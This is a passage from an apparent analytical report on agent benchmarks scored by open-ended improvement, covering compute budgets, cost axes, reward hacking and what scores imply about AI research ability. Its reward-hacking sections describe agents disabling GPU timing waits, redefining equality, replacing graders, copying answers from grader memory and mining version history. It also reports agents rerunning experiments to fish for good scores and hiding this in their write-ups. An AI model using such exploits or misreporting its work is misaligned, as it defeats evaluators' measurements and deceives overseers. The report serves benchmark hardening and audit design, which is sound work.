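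On ten of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a total of 256 steps, divided equally among 1 to 16 independent runs, and only the best result counted. A score of 1 is the best result any division of the steps achieved on a task.

| Runs | Steps per run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that one long run is better than several shorter ones, because restarting throws away what the agent has accumulated. Their results support a weaker claim, that very short runs waste the budget. Splitting the budget into four runs lowered the score by only 1%, and four runs side by side finish in a quarter of the time. The study also tested just one fairly weak model on ten tasks. Restarts would probably help more on tasks where luck matters more, such as the HPCAgent-Bench kernel for which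 identical runs produced code with half to 100 times the original speed.

Chi and colleagues also let the model work for 500 steps on each of the 47 tasks. The frequency of improvements at step t fell roughly as 1/t, and the size of the k-th improvement fell roughly as 1/k. The sum of 1/t grows approximately as a logarithm, so each doubling of the number of steps should produce roughly the same number of new improvements. The median task had seven improvements in 500 steps, or about 0.7 per doubling.

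Each improvement is also smaller than the last. If the first is worth 1, all seven together are worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6, and an eighth would add 0.125, or about 5%. By these rules, the agent would need roughly 800 more steps to find the eighth, for a total of about 1,300. These figures are rough because Chi and colleagues fixed the exponents at −1 before fitting the curves. Still, they help explain why an early lead can be large and why a score hardly changes near the end of a long run.

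### Scores as a function of tokens

*More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, shows how agents' scores rise with the number of tokens they may use. These scores are success rates rather than improvement scores. On software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. In AISI's own collection of cybersecurity tasks, models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some of these.

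These curves rise partly because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A larger budget therefore lets agents complete longer tasks. On an improvement-scored task, the curve rises because the agent keeps improving one solution, so AISI's numbers don't apply directly to such tasks.

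AISI had earlier limited agents to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, while acknowledging that this understated what the best models could do. That is a sensible reason for a fixed budget, but the new results weaken it, because newer models make better use of extra tokens and a fixed budget can therefore hide part of the progress. AISI estimated time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

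Other evidence suggests that the curves eventually flatten. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a plateau beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. AISI also found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Most improvement-scored tasks allow this, so their curves should flatten relatively late.

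In a separate analysis of difficult cybersecurity challenges, AISI found that the cost per success first falls as the token budget grows and then rises. Very small budgets produce hardly any successes, while very large ones mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A buyer might choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but a risk assessor would also have to consider larger budgets, since an attacker may be willing to pay more per success.

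### Equal hours, equal money or equal attempts

Wijk and colleagues gave experts and agents equal hours, but other comparisons are also fair. Suppose an expert's eight-hour attempt costs $1,200 and scores 0.6 on average, while an agent's two-hour attempt costs $20 and scores 0.2 on average. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each side keeps its best result.

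| Comparison | Expert attempts | Agent attempts | Experts' best | Agent's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Equal attempts | 4 | 4 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| Equal hours (32) | 4 | 16 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| Equal money ($4,800) | 4 | 240 | 1.01 | 1.32 |

The experts win easily when both sides have equal attempts, win narrowly with equal hours, and don't win with equal money. Giving both sides equal attempts comes closest to comparing skill, because neither side gets more chances to be lucky. Comparing them at equal hours is useful to someone with a deadline, although an agent can run its attempts in parallel and finish far sooner than its total hours suggest.

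METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) argues for measuring budgets in money, because a laboratory choosing between hiring people and running agents pays for both in dollars. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, had taken them about 140 hours of work. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates and concluded that each further 1% reduction would take roughly 16 hours, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000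 and five days each.

The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their solutions again. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. The project's maintainer would have accepted only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, mostly because some changes were fitted too closely to the exact target.

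These horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If people needed $1,000 for each 1%, the horizons would be $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, which reverses their order. At $10,000 they would be $14,400 and $9,400. The comparison also favours people, because METR's estimate of the human cost leaves out computing, while experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The estimate also leaves out background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year, compared with METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on the project.

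An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 will not necessarily beat a person with $2,000 if it is run twice. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents can reach only the low ones, so the first run picks most of them and the second finds few left, while people can go on to the higher branches. For the same reason, the 240 attempts in the table would probably achieve less than 1.32, a figure based on a normal distribution, which has no upper limit on results.

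An expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. For an agent that is ahead at every budget, METR suggests comparing what people and the agent each spend to reach the same score. This comparison may already matter on some tasks, because the NanoGPT results are for older models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR tested neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, and that stronger models have followed since.

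Money seems the right basis for deciding whether to replace human work, but the answer will go out of date whenever wages or token prices change. Hours are more stable, and they determine how soon a result arrives. A study that records tokens, compute, working time and attempts can report all three comparisons from the same runs.

### Cost beside the score

Agents with the same score can differ greatly in cost. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 can't be distinguished by their pass/fail results. Among the six that log their tokens, Dong and colleagues found that the highest median number of tokens per run was 7.3 times the lowest. For the four agents they could price, the median cost ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of these used the model with the highest price per token, so neither the token count nor the price per token is a good guide to the total cost.

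A score that combines cost and quality needs an exchange rate between them, and no single rate suits every user. Suppose one agent compresses the files to 24.0 MB for $10 and another compresses them to 20.0 MB for $40. A combined score could subtract λ times the logarithm of the cost from the logarithm of the quality, where λ is the exchange rate. The second agent's archive is better by a factor of 1.2 and costs four times as much to produce, so it scores higher only if λ is below ln 1.2 / ln 4, or about 0.13. A company that will store a million copies would pay the extra $30, but someone with a single copy probably wouldn't.

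Costs also vary far more than quality, so they tend to dominate a combined score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a leaderboard on which the cost of one benchmark run varies by four orders of magnitude across tasks. When Dong and colleagues tried a combined score on ALE-Bench, its ranking correlated at −0.35 with the later models' contest ratings, so better models tended to rank lower. Changing λ from 0.5 to 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs.

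Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost on a separate axis from score and marking the agents that no other agent beats on one measure without losing on the other. Anyone who claims an overall lead should state the exchange rates for which it holds. The 20.0 MB archive leads for every λ below 0.13. FrontierSWE already reports each model's average cost and duration alongside its mean score. Dong and colleagues would also publish token counts and a dated price list, so that readers can update the costs when prices change without changing the scores.

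## Raising the score without improving the system

Extra time gives an agent more chances to improve a system, but also more chances to raise the score without doing so. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents must speed up the server software that runs a language model. With eight hours instead of two, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average speedup fell slightly, from 2.96 to 2.81, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 3.37 to 3.24. This was partly because more runs ended with a broken server or with signs of *reward hacking*, raising the measured score in a way the task's designers did not intend and would not accept.

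The term comes from reinforcement learning. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that a badly designed training task can lead a model to an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Both halves of the definition are needed, because an agent that finds an algorithm the designers never thought of has done something they didn't intend but would gladly accept.

### Why an open scale attracts exploits

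On an open scale, unlike on a pass/fail task, an agent that already has an honest solution can still raise its score by cheating, and an exploit can score far above any honest solution. In the compression task, the best of the five honest archives is 20.0 MB and has a log-ratio score of 1.82. An agent that got the grader to record an archive of 1,000 bytes would score 46.

If the benchmark gives every detected exploit a score of 0, the last two columns of the table show how likely detection must be before honest work scores better on average than the exploit.

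| Scale | Undetected exploit scores | If the honest archive is 22.5 MB | If the honest archive is 29.0 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at 1 | 1 | any chance | 85% |
| Clipped at 3 | 3 | 57% | 95% |
| No limit | 46 | 97% | 99.7% |

Capping the score at 1 removes the advantage of cheating for an agent that already beats the reference, but a weak agent can still raise its score from 0.15 to 1 by cheating.

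Exploits can also take fewer tokens than honest work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found that runs with attempted exploits used 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest runs used on the same task.

The best-known comparison of open and capped scores is in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks whose scores can't exceed 1. On RE-Bench, where results can beat the reference solution, it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. This is what we would expect if open scores encourage reward hacking, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. On RE-Bench the agent could read the whole scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may suggest the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with a different harness.

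A model also gains nothing by scoring well in an evaluation. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned reward, and carried the habit over to tasks that looked similar. If so, changing a benchmark's scale may prevent fewer attempts to cheat than the table suggests, though it still limits how much a successful attempt distorts the ranking.

### Exploits, overfitting and good ideas

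Suppose an agent changes a library function so that it stores each answer and reuses it when the input repeats. If the benchmark calls the function 100 times on one input to reduce timing noise, 99 of those calls take almost no time, and the measured speedup is close to 100x. The change would help only users who often repeat inputs. Whether it is a hack depends on what the function is for, which may not be in the specification.

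A useful test from *PERFOPT-Bench* is to replace the benchmark's data with equivalent data and see whether the gain survives. A better algorithm should pass, but the stored answers will pass only if the new data also repeats inputs, so the benchmark's builders still have to decide what counts as equivalent.

*Overfitting* fails the same test without being a hack. An agent that overfits has done the engineering work but tuned it too closely to the examples it could see. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, by scoring the finished work both on cases the agents had been able to use and on hidden ones. On a 100-point scale, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases, or 12 points lower excluding two tasks whose hidden cases deliberately came from a different setting. Only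 1.3% of the runs contained an attempted exploit, so nearly all of the gap has other causes, which an audit that looked only for cheating would miss.

Exploit attempts can be hard to distinguish from failures to test widely enough. One OWE-Bench task is to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of the Python language. In seven runs, Google's Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded fast routes for functions in the public examples, which Cole and colleagues counted as exploit attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts that sped up single practice programs instead of the interpreter, which they treated as a failure to test widely enough. They count an exploit only if the agent's commands show that it pursued the score without doing the intended work. The agent's stated reasoning can support the finding but isn't required, because models reveal very different amounts of it.

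An agent can also break a rule and still produce something useful. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists calling an existing library as a common hack when the task is to write new code for the graphics processor. The library gives correct answers and may well be faster than anything the agent would have written. A user who only wants speed should use it, but calling it is little evidence of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

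### What exploits attack

Some exploits interfere with timing. A graphics processor runs alongside the main processor, so timing code has to wait for it to finish before stopping the clock. In one of METR's examples, o3's program disabled that wait, so the benchmark stopped the clock before any real work would have finished.

Others tamper with the correctness check. On another task, o3 redefined equality so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded. On a third, it replaced the function that graded programming solutions with one that always reported success.

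Agents can target the test inputs because a program that knows them in advance can prepare for them. Argon's fast routes for MicroPython are an example. In two other OWE-Bench runs, Sol tried and failed to reconstruct the hidden cases by guessing the random seeds that generated them.

An agent can copy the reference answer if its program can access it. The o3 program that disabled the wait also searched the running grader's memory for the answer the grader had already computed, and returned that. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a cruder version, in which programs that do nothing pass because the grader reads their output from reused memory that may still hold a correct answer.

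Reference solutions also leak through a software project's version history, which often contains the change that the agent has to write. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of a system of AI agents, found the upstream fix in the history supplied with one public set of tasks, and found reference programs on a forgotten branch in another.

### Sakana's kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors and, the company said, made programs 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside users soon tried the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle bug in the code and said that the wildly different results of Sakana's own two timing runs should have made the company stop and think.

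Sakana then acknowledged that its system had cheated. According to the statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system combined a language model with an evolutionary search, which tries many variants and keeps those that score best. Such a search can find exploits without any intention to cheat. If one variant in a thousand happens to get past the check and appears 50 times as fast, the search will keep it and build on it.

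### How often agents do it

Audits since then have produced very different rates:

| Audit | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025 | o3 on HCAST | 0.7% of runs |
| METR, June 2025 | o3 on RE-Bench | about 30% of runs, and every run on one task |
| GSO, November 2025 | recent models on 102 code-speed tasks | 30% of attempts on average |
| *SWE-Marathon*, June 2026 | 20 long software tasks | attempts on 15 tasks, none rewarded |
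| *InferenceBench*, July 2026 | 180 runs | 6.1% of runs flagged |
| Cole and colleagues, November 2026 | 2,912 runs by 14 models | attempts in 1.3% of runs, 0.3% rewarded |

Shetty and Jain (2025), two of GSO's creators, audited the benchmark and found that 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. For some models, including o3, the figure was as high as 30%. The hacks included storing answers, fitting the code to the test inputs and deleting features to make a program look faster. GSO's instructions already told agents not to over-optimise for the specific inputs.

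The audits don't measure the same thing, so the table doesn't necessarily show steady improvement from 2025 to 2026. Shetty and Jain count overfitting to the tests as a hack, whereas Cole and colleagues mostly don't. Their benchmark also keeps the grader out of the agent's reach, which may discourage some attempts at hacking and certainly makes them less likely to succeed.

Rates per task and per run can't be compared directly. If each run has a 1.3% chance of containing an attempt and each task gets 112 runs, as on OWE-Bench, the chance of at least one attempt on a given task is 1 − 0.987¹¹², or about 77%. Attempts on 15 of 20 tasks could therefore reflect a low rate per run.

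A single task can also account for much of a model's rate. Argon has the highest rate on OWE-Bench, with attempts in 11 of its 208 runs (5.3%), but 7 of those 11 runs were on MicroPython. On the other 25 tasks, its rate was 2%.

METR's results are the strongest evidence that some models cheat knowingly. After o3 produced one of its exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it said no every time. METR knew of only one person who had done anything similar on its tasks, even though it paid people for high scores. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

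### A faster program that SPEC ruled out

The hardest case predates most of these agents and involves no false measurement. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes sets of programs that manufacturers use to compare processors, and the manufacturer supplies both the machine and the compiler. In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to many published results because of an optimisation in Intel's compiler, according to ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number at more than 2,600.

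The optimisation sped up one program, which converts XML documents into other formats. The speedup was real, but SPEC objected because the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC will publish no more results with this optimisation but will leave the old ones in its database for historical reference, according to the ruling reprinted in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*.

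ServeTheHome compared a machine from before the change with a newer one whose compiler no longer had the optimisation. The newer machine was faster on nine of the suite's ten programs but noticeably slower on the XML program. The site estimates that the optimisation raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. SPEC combines the programs' scores with a geometric mean, so making one program in ten 50% faster multiplies the overall score by 1.5^(1/10). This is an increase of about 4%, which is enough to matter when comparing competing processors.

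The optimisation would have been useful to someone who runs this XML program all day, but few buyers do. Most use the score to predict how fast their own programs will run, so SPEC's rules for the 2017 suites required an optimisation to improve "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". SPEC also acknowledged that it is sometimes hard to tell whether an optimisation meets this requirement.

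The SPEC rules for the 2026 suites ban any "benchmark special", a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. A method counts as a special if, for example, it recognises the benchmark by name or needs information that only the benchmark could have supplied. SPEC clears a method if it speeds up some independent real-world code by more than 1.75%, based on the medians of ten runs with and without it. If a method meets both of these tests or neither, SPEC considers softer evidence, such as whether an open community compiler has adopted it.

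The 1.75% test is a good model for agent benchmarks because anybody can run it, but it is lenient. A trick can pass on a single fragment of one real program, so a manufacturer with time to search might find a fragment that lets a fairly narrow trick pass.

How strictly such a rule should apply to agents depends on the task. When an agent speeds up a compiler, the larger class is all the programs that people might compile, so a change that helps only the test programs is worth little. When it speeds up one software project, the task calls for changes that help only that project, and the larger class is the project's other inputs. The Hutter Prize is looser still and allows entries to be tuned to its one file.

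### What the defences miss

Hidden and varied inputs are the natural defence against programs tailored to the test. All seven of Argon's MicroPython attempts failed on hidden checks. But hidden inputs don't stop exploits that work on any input, such as switching off the timer's wait or copying an answer from the grader's memory.

Grading in a separate environment protects the timer and the checking code from changes the agent makes while it works. On OWE-Bench, the grader takes only the files the agent was supposed to submit and tests them offline with its own clean copy of the checks. One model tried to hide forbidden changes by editing the tool that collects submissions, but it gained nothing. Cole and colleagues report that no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

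Even so, the grader has to run the submitted program, and o3's worst exploits took effect during that run. A careful design therefore runs the submission in its own process, keeps the reference answer out of that process, and measures time and correctness from outside. A separate grader also can't tell whether a correct-looking answer came from the intended work. In ten OWE-Bench runs, agents asked to write a program that turns drawings into three-dimensional models instead submitted one that returned stored public examples. Six of these runs earned some reward, but only a little, because the designers had set the baseline at the score that such copying gets.

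Hardware limits can expose impossible results. One server in *InferenceBench* reported 118 million tokens per second from a model with about 7 billion parameters on one NVIDIA H100. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so this would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, well over a thousand times what the chip can do at the usual precision. The server had passed the quality check with 122 correct answers, just above the minimum of 121.6. Hardware limits can't catch modest exploits, though, because a false speedup of 3 would look plausible if the hardware allowed a speedup of 20.

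Reviewing logs and code can catch exploits of any size. Shetty and Jain give OpenAI's GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change and the agent's change, ask it several times whether the agent hacked the task, and take the majority verdict. They tuned the system by checking hundreds of its findings by hand. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge detects reward hacking very well in unambiguous cases. Repeated votes reduce random errors, but if the judge misunderstands a clever optimisation, it will probably do so every time.

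When hacks are rare, even an accurate reviewer raises many false alarms. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. On OWE-Bench's 2,912 runs, it would flag about 34 of the 38 hacking attempts and 57 honest runs, so most of its flags would be wrong. METR had people check what its AI reviewers found, as did Cole and colleagues.

Reviewers also miss hacks. METR searched one set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with an AI monitor and by inspecting unusually high scores. The monitor found four hacks and the inspection found three, including two that the monitor also found, so together they found five. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so both would have missed one. The estimate is rough because the counts are so small, and the true total could be higher because both methods probably miss the same subtle hacks.

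Rules against cheating are easy to write, but they don't prevent much of it. METR added various instructions to one RE-Bench task, including one not to cheat, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, it planned one in 14 of 20 runs. o3 dates from early 2025, and newer models may follow such instructions better. Rules are still worth writing because evaluators can use them afterwards to decide whether a trick was allowed.

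Designers can also attack their own benchmark before release. Cole and colleagues told agents to maximise their scores without doing the intended work, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses a similar instruction on KernelBench, telling an agent to get the highest speedup by any means it can find. Such attacks find many flaws but seldom all of them. The *Avalon-M1* team audited its training tasks before training and still merged 305 fixes across 114 task repositories during the run, though some of these repaired broken tasks rather than exploits.

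### Scores that are too good

Exploits often produce suspiciously high scores. METR found its RE-Bench cases by looking for abnormally high scores, and *PERFOPT-Bench* began its audit after a few speedups were far larger than any it could verify. In Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the warning sign was that the company's model suddenly rose to first place on one coding benchmark without a similar jump on others. The model had found the reference solutions in the projects' version history. After Poolside closed that route, a review found further layers of hacks, and changing the benchmark alone could not prevent the deepest ones.

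This kind of detection needs the uncapped score. METR couldn't use it on HCAST, where scores stop at 1 and a hack looks like any other success. A benchmark can publish a capped score and still keep the uncapped one for auditing.

Checking only high-scoring runs misses some hacks. When METR read every run on the tasks where it had found suspicious scores, it found far more attempts, because many had failed and so had not produced such scores. On GSO, most hacks were too crude to produce outstanding results. Shetty and Jain found fewer of them as they raised the required speed towards the expert's, so an auditor who checked only the fastest submissions would have missed a large share.

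A sensible rule is to re-measure and review any result that beats the best verified result by a wide margin, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample also lets evaluators estimate how many hacks the other checks miss.

### Scoring a detected hack

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts. Eight are honest and average 0.5. The other two are hacks on hard tasks, where an honest attempt would have scored 0.1, and each has a clipped score of 3.

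| Treatment of the two hacks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keep the scores | 1.00 |
| Leave the runs out | 0.50 |
| Count them as 0 | 0.40 |
| Replace them with honest attempts | 0.42 |

Excluding hacked runs from the average rewards an agent for cheating on the tasks it finds hardest, because those tasks no longer lower its score. METR excludes successful hacks from its reported results. This is easier to defend when the aim is to estimate what a model can do, since a hacked run gives little evidence of what the model can do without cheating. Rerunning the task until the agent attempts it without cheating would be better.

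Scoring a hack as 0 suits a benchmark that ranks agents by the work they deliver. Cole and colleagues do this, and Dong and colleagues get the same result by treating a hack as a failure of the validity gate. *InferenceBench* gives a flagged run a speedup of 1, the same as a server that doesn't start. All three treat cheating as no worse than achieving nothing. As with ordinary failures, that score is too high if the user would have deployed the hacked version.

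An average score doesn't show how often an agent tries to cheat, so it helps to report that rate separately. An agent that tries to cheat in a tenth of its runs, and fails each time, may still have a respectable score, but many users would want to know about the attempts. GSO publishes a hack-adjusted score beside the original one, and Cole and colleagues list each model's attempts. It is probably best to count confirmed hacks as 0 in the main score, report attempted and successful hacks separately, and make the raw results available for anyone who disagrees with the scoring.

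People are likely to disagree about these decisions, because a wrong accusation can erase a real discovery. Cole and colleagues did not count 11 borderline cases, but published them with the rest of the audit. They also found that setting eight scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no rank. If such decisions do change the order on a benchmark, the leaderboard should show the ranking with and without them.

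## What a high improvement score says about an agent's ability

An improvement score earned without cheating shows that an agent made one system better by one measure. Safety evaluators usually want to know something broader, such as whether the agent could speed up AI research. An agent that is good at editing training code or speeding up processor kernels might be able to, because AI companies use both to train their models. If the resulting models are even better at improving their successors, a loop researchers call *recursive self-improvement*, models could improve faster than anyone can check them for danger.

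A high improvement score shows that an agent can do AI research only if three assumptions hold. The first is that the tasks resemble what AI researchers do. The second is that gains on a small model trained for a few hours transfer to the large models that companies build. The third is that finding a good objective is not the hard part of research, since the benchmark designers have already done that for these tasks. The evidence from 2026 supports the first assumption better than the second, and gives the most reason to doubt the third.

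### Eight times as fast, but behind random search

*InferenceBench* closely resembles work that AI companies pay engineers to do. Each agent gets a language model with about 7 billion parameters, one NVIDIA H100 processor and two hours to build a server that answers requests as fast as possible. The agent has internet access and may install any software, but gets no starting program. The benchmark separately scores the delay before a reply starts, the time per token after that, the number of requests completed per second under heavy load, and a combination of the three. To be valid, a result must keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, and an AI reviewer checks for cheating.

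The overall score is the geometric mean of four speedups over an unoptimised server. The 15 agent configurations included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The table compares some of these configurations with simpler methods.

| Method | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Automatic search over vLLM's settings | 11.53 |
| Random search over vLLM's settings | 10.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best agent | 8.08 |
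| GPT-5.5 | 4.22 |
| vLLM with its default settings | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25 |

vLLM is free software for running language models. Installing it and changing nothing gives two thirds of the best agent's gain on a logarithmic scale, and trying its settings at random for two hours gives more than any agent achieved. The comparison favours the searches somewhat, because people had set them up and listed the settings they could vary. But those settings are in vLLM's documentation, and 169 of the agents' 180 runs ended with a vLLM server anyway. A score of 8.08 is therefore good evidence that an agent can assemble a working server unaided, and hardly any evidence of insight into how to make one fast.

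The agents knew the techniques. In 96% of runs they mentioned quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and time, but the median run tried only one set of non-default settings in two hours. Agents also lost good results. If each run is scored by the best valid server it measured at any point, Claude Opus 4.6's score rises from 3.89 to 7.77.

Some agents did much better with a different prompt, which told them to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time, record every result and keep the last 15 minutes for validation. The prompt contained no technical hints, but Opus 4.7's speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61, and 11 of its 12 runs passed the gates instead of five. GPT-5.4's speedup rose only from 5.08 to 5.51. Opus 4.7's low score with the original prompt therefore mostly reflected poor experimental habits that a paragraph of instructions could correct.

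Gains on one language model were also a poor guide to gains on another. GPT-5.4's speedup rose from 5.08 to 10.79 when the task used Qwen3-8B instead, and fell to 2.24 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where only five of 12 runs were valid.

### Tuning a run or changing how a model learns

A better training algorithm would improve every model trained with it, including future agents. *AI4AI-Bench* tests whether agents can improve the training algorithms in ten research repositories, each with a different kind. After four hours of work with a quick proxy measure, the agent submits only its code. The benchmark runs that code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model on the final metric, which the agent could not check. Researchers work under a similar constraint, since they can try an idea in minutes but may need a day's training to find out whether it works.

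On each task, a model that has learned nothing scores 0, the repository's own algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1. The mean score across 290 attempts by 29 configurations was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the six models at 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithm to the best possible result. But that result is often unattainable. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty, which no model could do. The low mean is therefore weak evidence that the agents missed large improvements that were possible.

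The comparison with the original code is easier to interpret. The agent left the repository worse off in 124 of the 290 attempts, including 19 that produced no usable model. Many of the other 105 were only slightly worse, as expected by chance when changes make no real difference. Still, a result that looks good after minutes on a proxy can disappear in a full run.

The benchmark also records what the agents changed. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 altered only how training was run, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved copy of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the loss it minimised or the rule for updating it, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger agents made such changes more often, so the changes themselves may account for only part of the gap. Agents also attempted them more often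 when allowed to reason for longer, from 8% of submissions at the lowest effort setting to 64% at the highest.

An agent can change how a model learns without inventing anything. In one task, a model learns to solve board puzzles by trial and error. Several agents got a perfect score by instead computing the best move in many puzzles and training the model to copy it. Learning from correct examples is one of the oldest ideas in the field, and it works here because a program can find the correct move. The agents chose well, but their solution would not help with the many problems for which nobody can compute the right answer. Excluding this task lowers the best configuration's average score from 0.288 to 0.209.

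### Rediscovering a published method

To test for invention, an evaluator needs a problem that has a known solution the agent hasn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The agents had no internet access and had to do all the work themselves, from coming up with the idea to analysing the experiments.

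Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, or one graphics processor running for 125 days. That is 750 times the exploration time in AI4AI-Bench, so a lack of computing power is much less likely to explain a poor result.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to Sol. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

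Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol's write-up left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, though they can't say how much was cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

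The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper, and both seemed to remember its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the full text. The agents therefore struggled to carry out a good idea as well as to find one, so a low score on this test can't be attributed to a lack of originality alone.

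InnovationEval is a demanding test, but so far it is based on a single paper. It also compares agents with SDPO, a method already known to work, whereas most research ideas fail. A human researcher given the same computing time might well have failed too, so 15% of SDPO's gain isn't 15% of what a typical researcher would achieve. The reruns and misleading write-ups are more worrying than the score because they don't depend on that comparison.

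Agents can sometimes add new ideas when feedback is fast. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible, in which each run takes little enough compute for the evaluators to repeat every solution 200 times. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, and all their runs ended up with schedules of roughly the same length. Fable went further and added its own ideas to the fastest known solution. The contrast with its failure on InnovationEval suggests that agents invent much more easily when they can test ideas almost immediately, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

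### Research without a score

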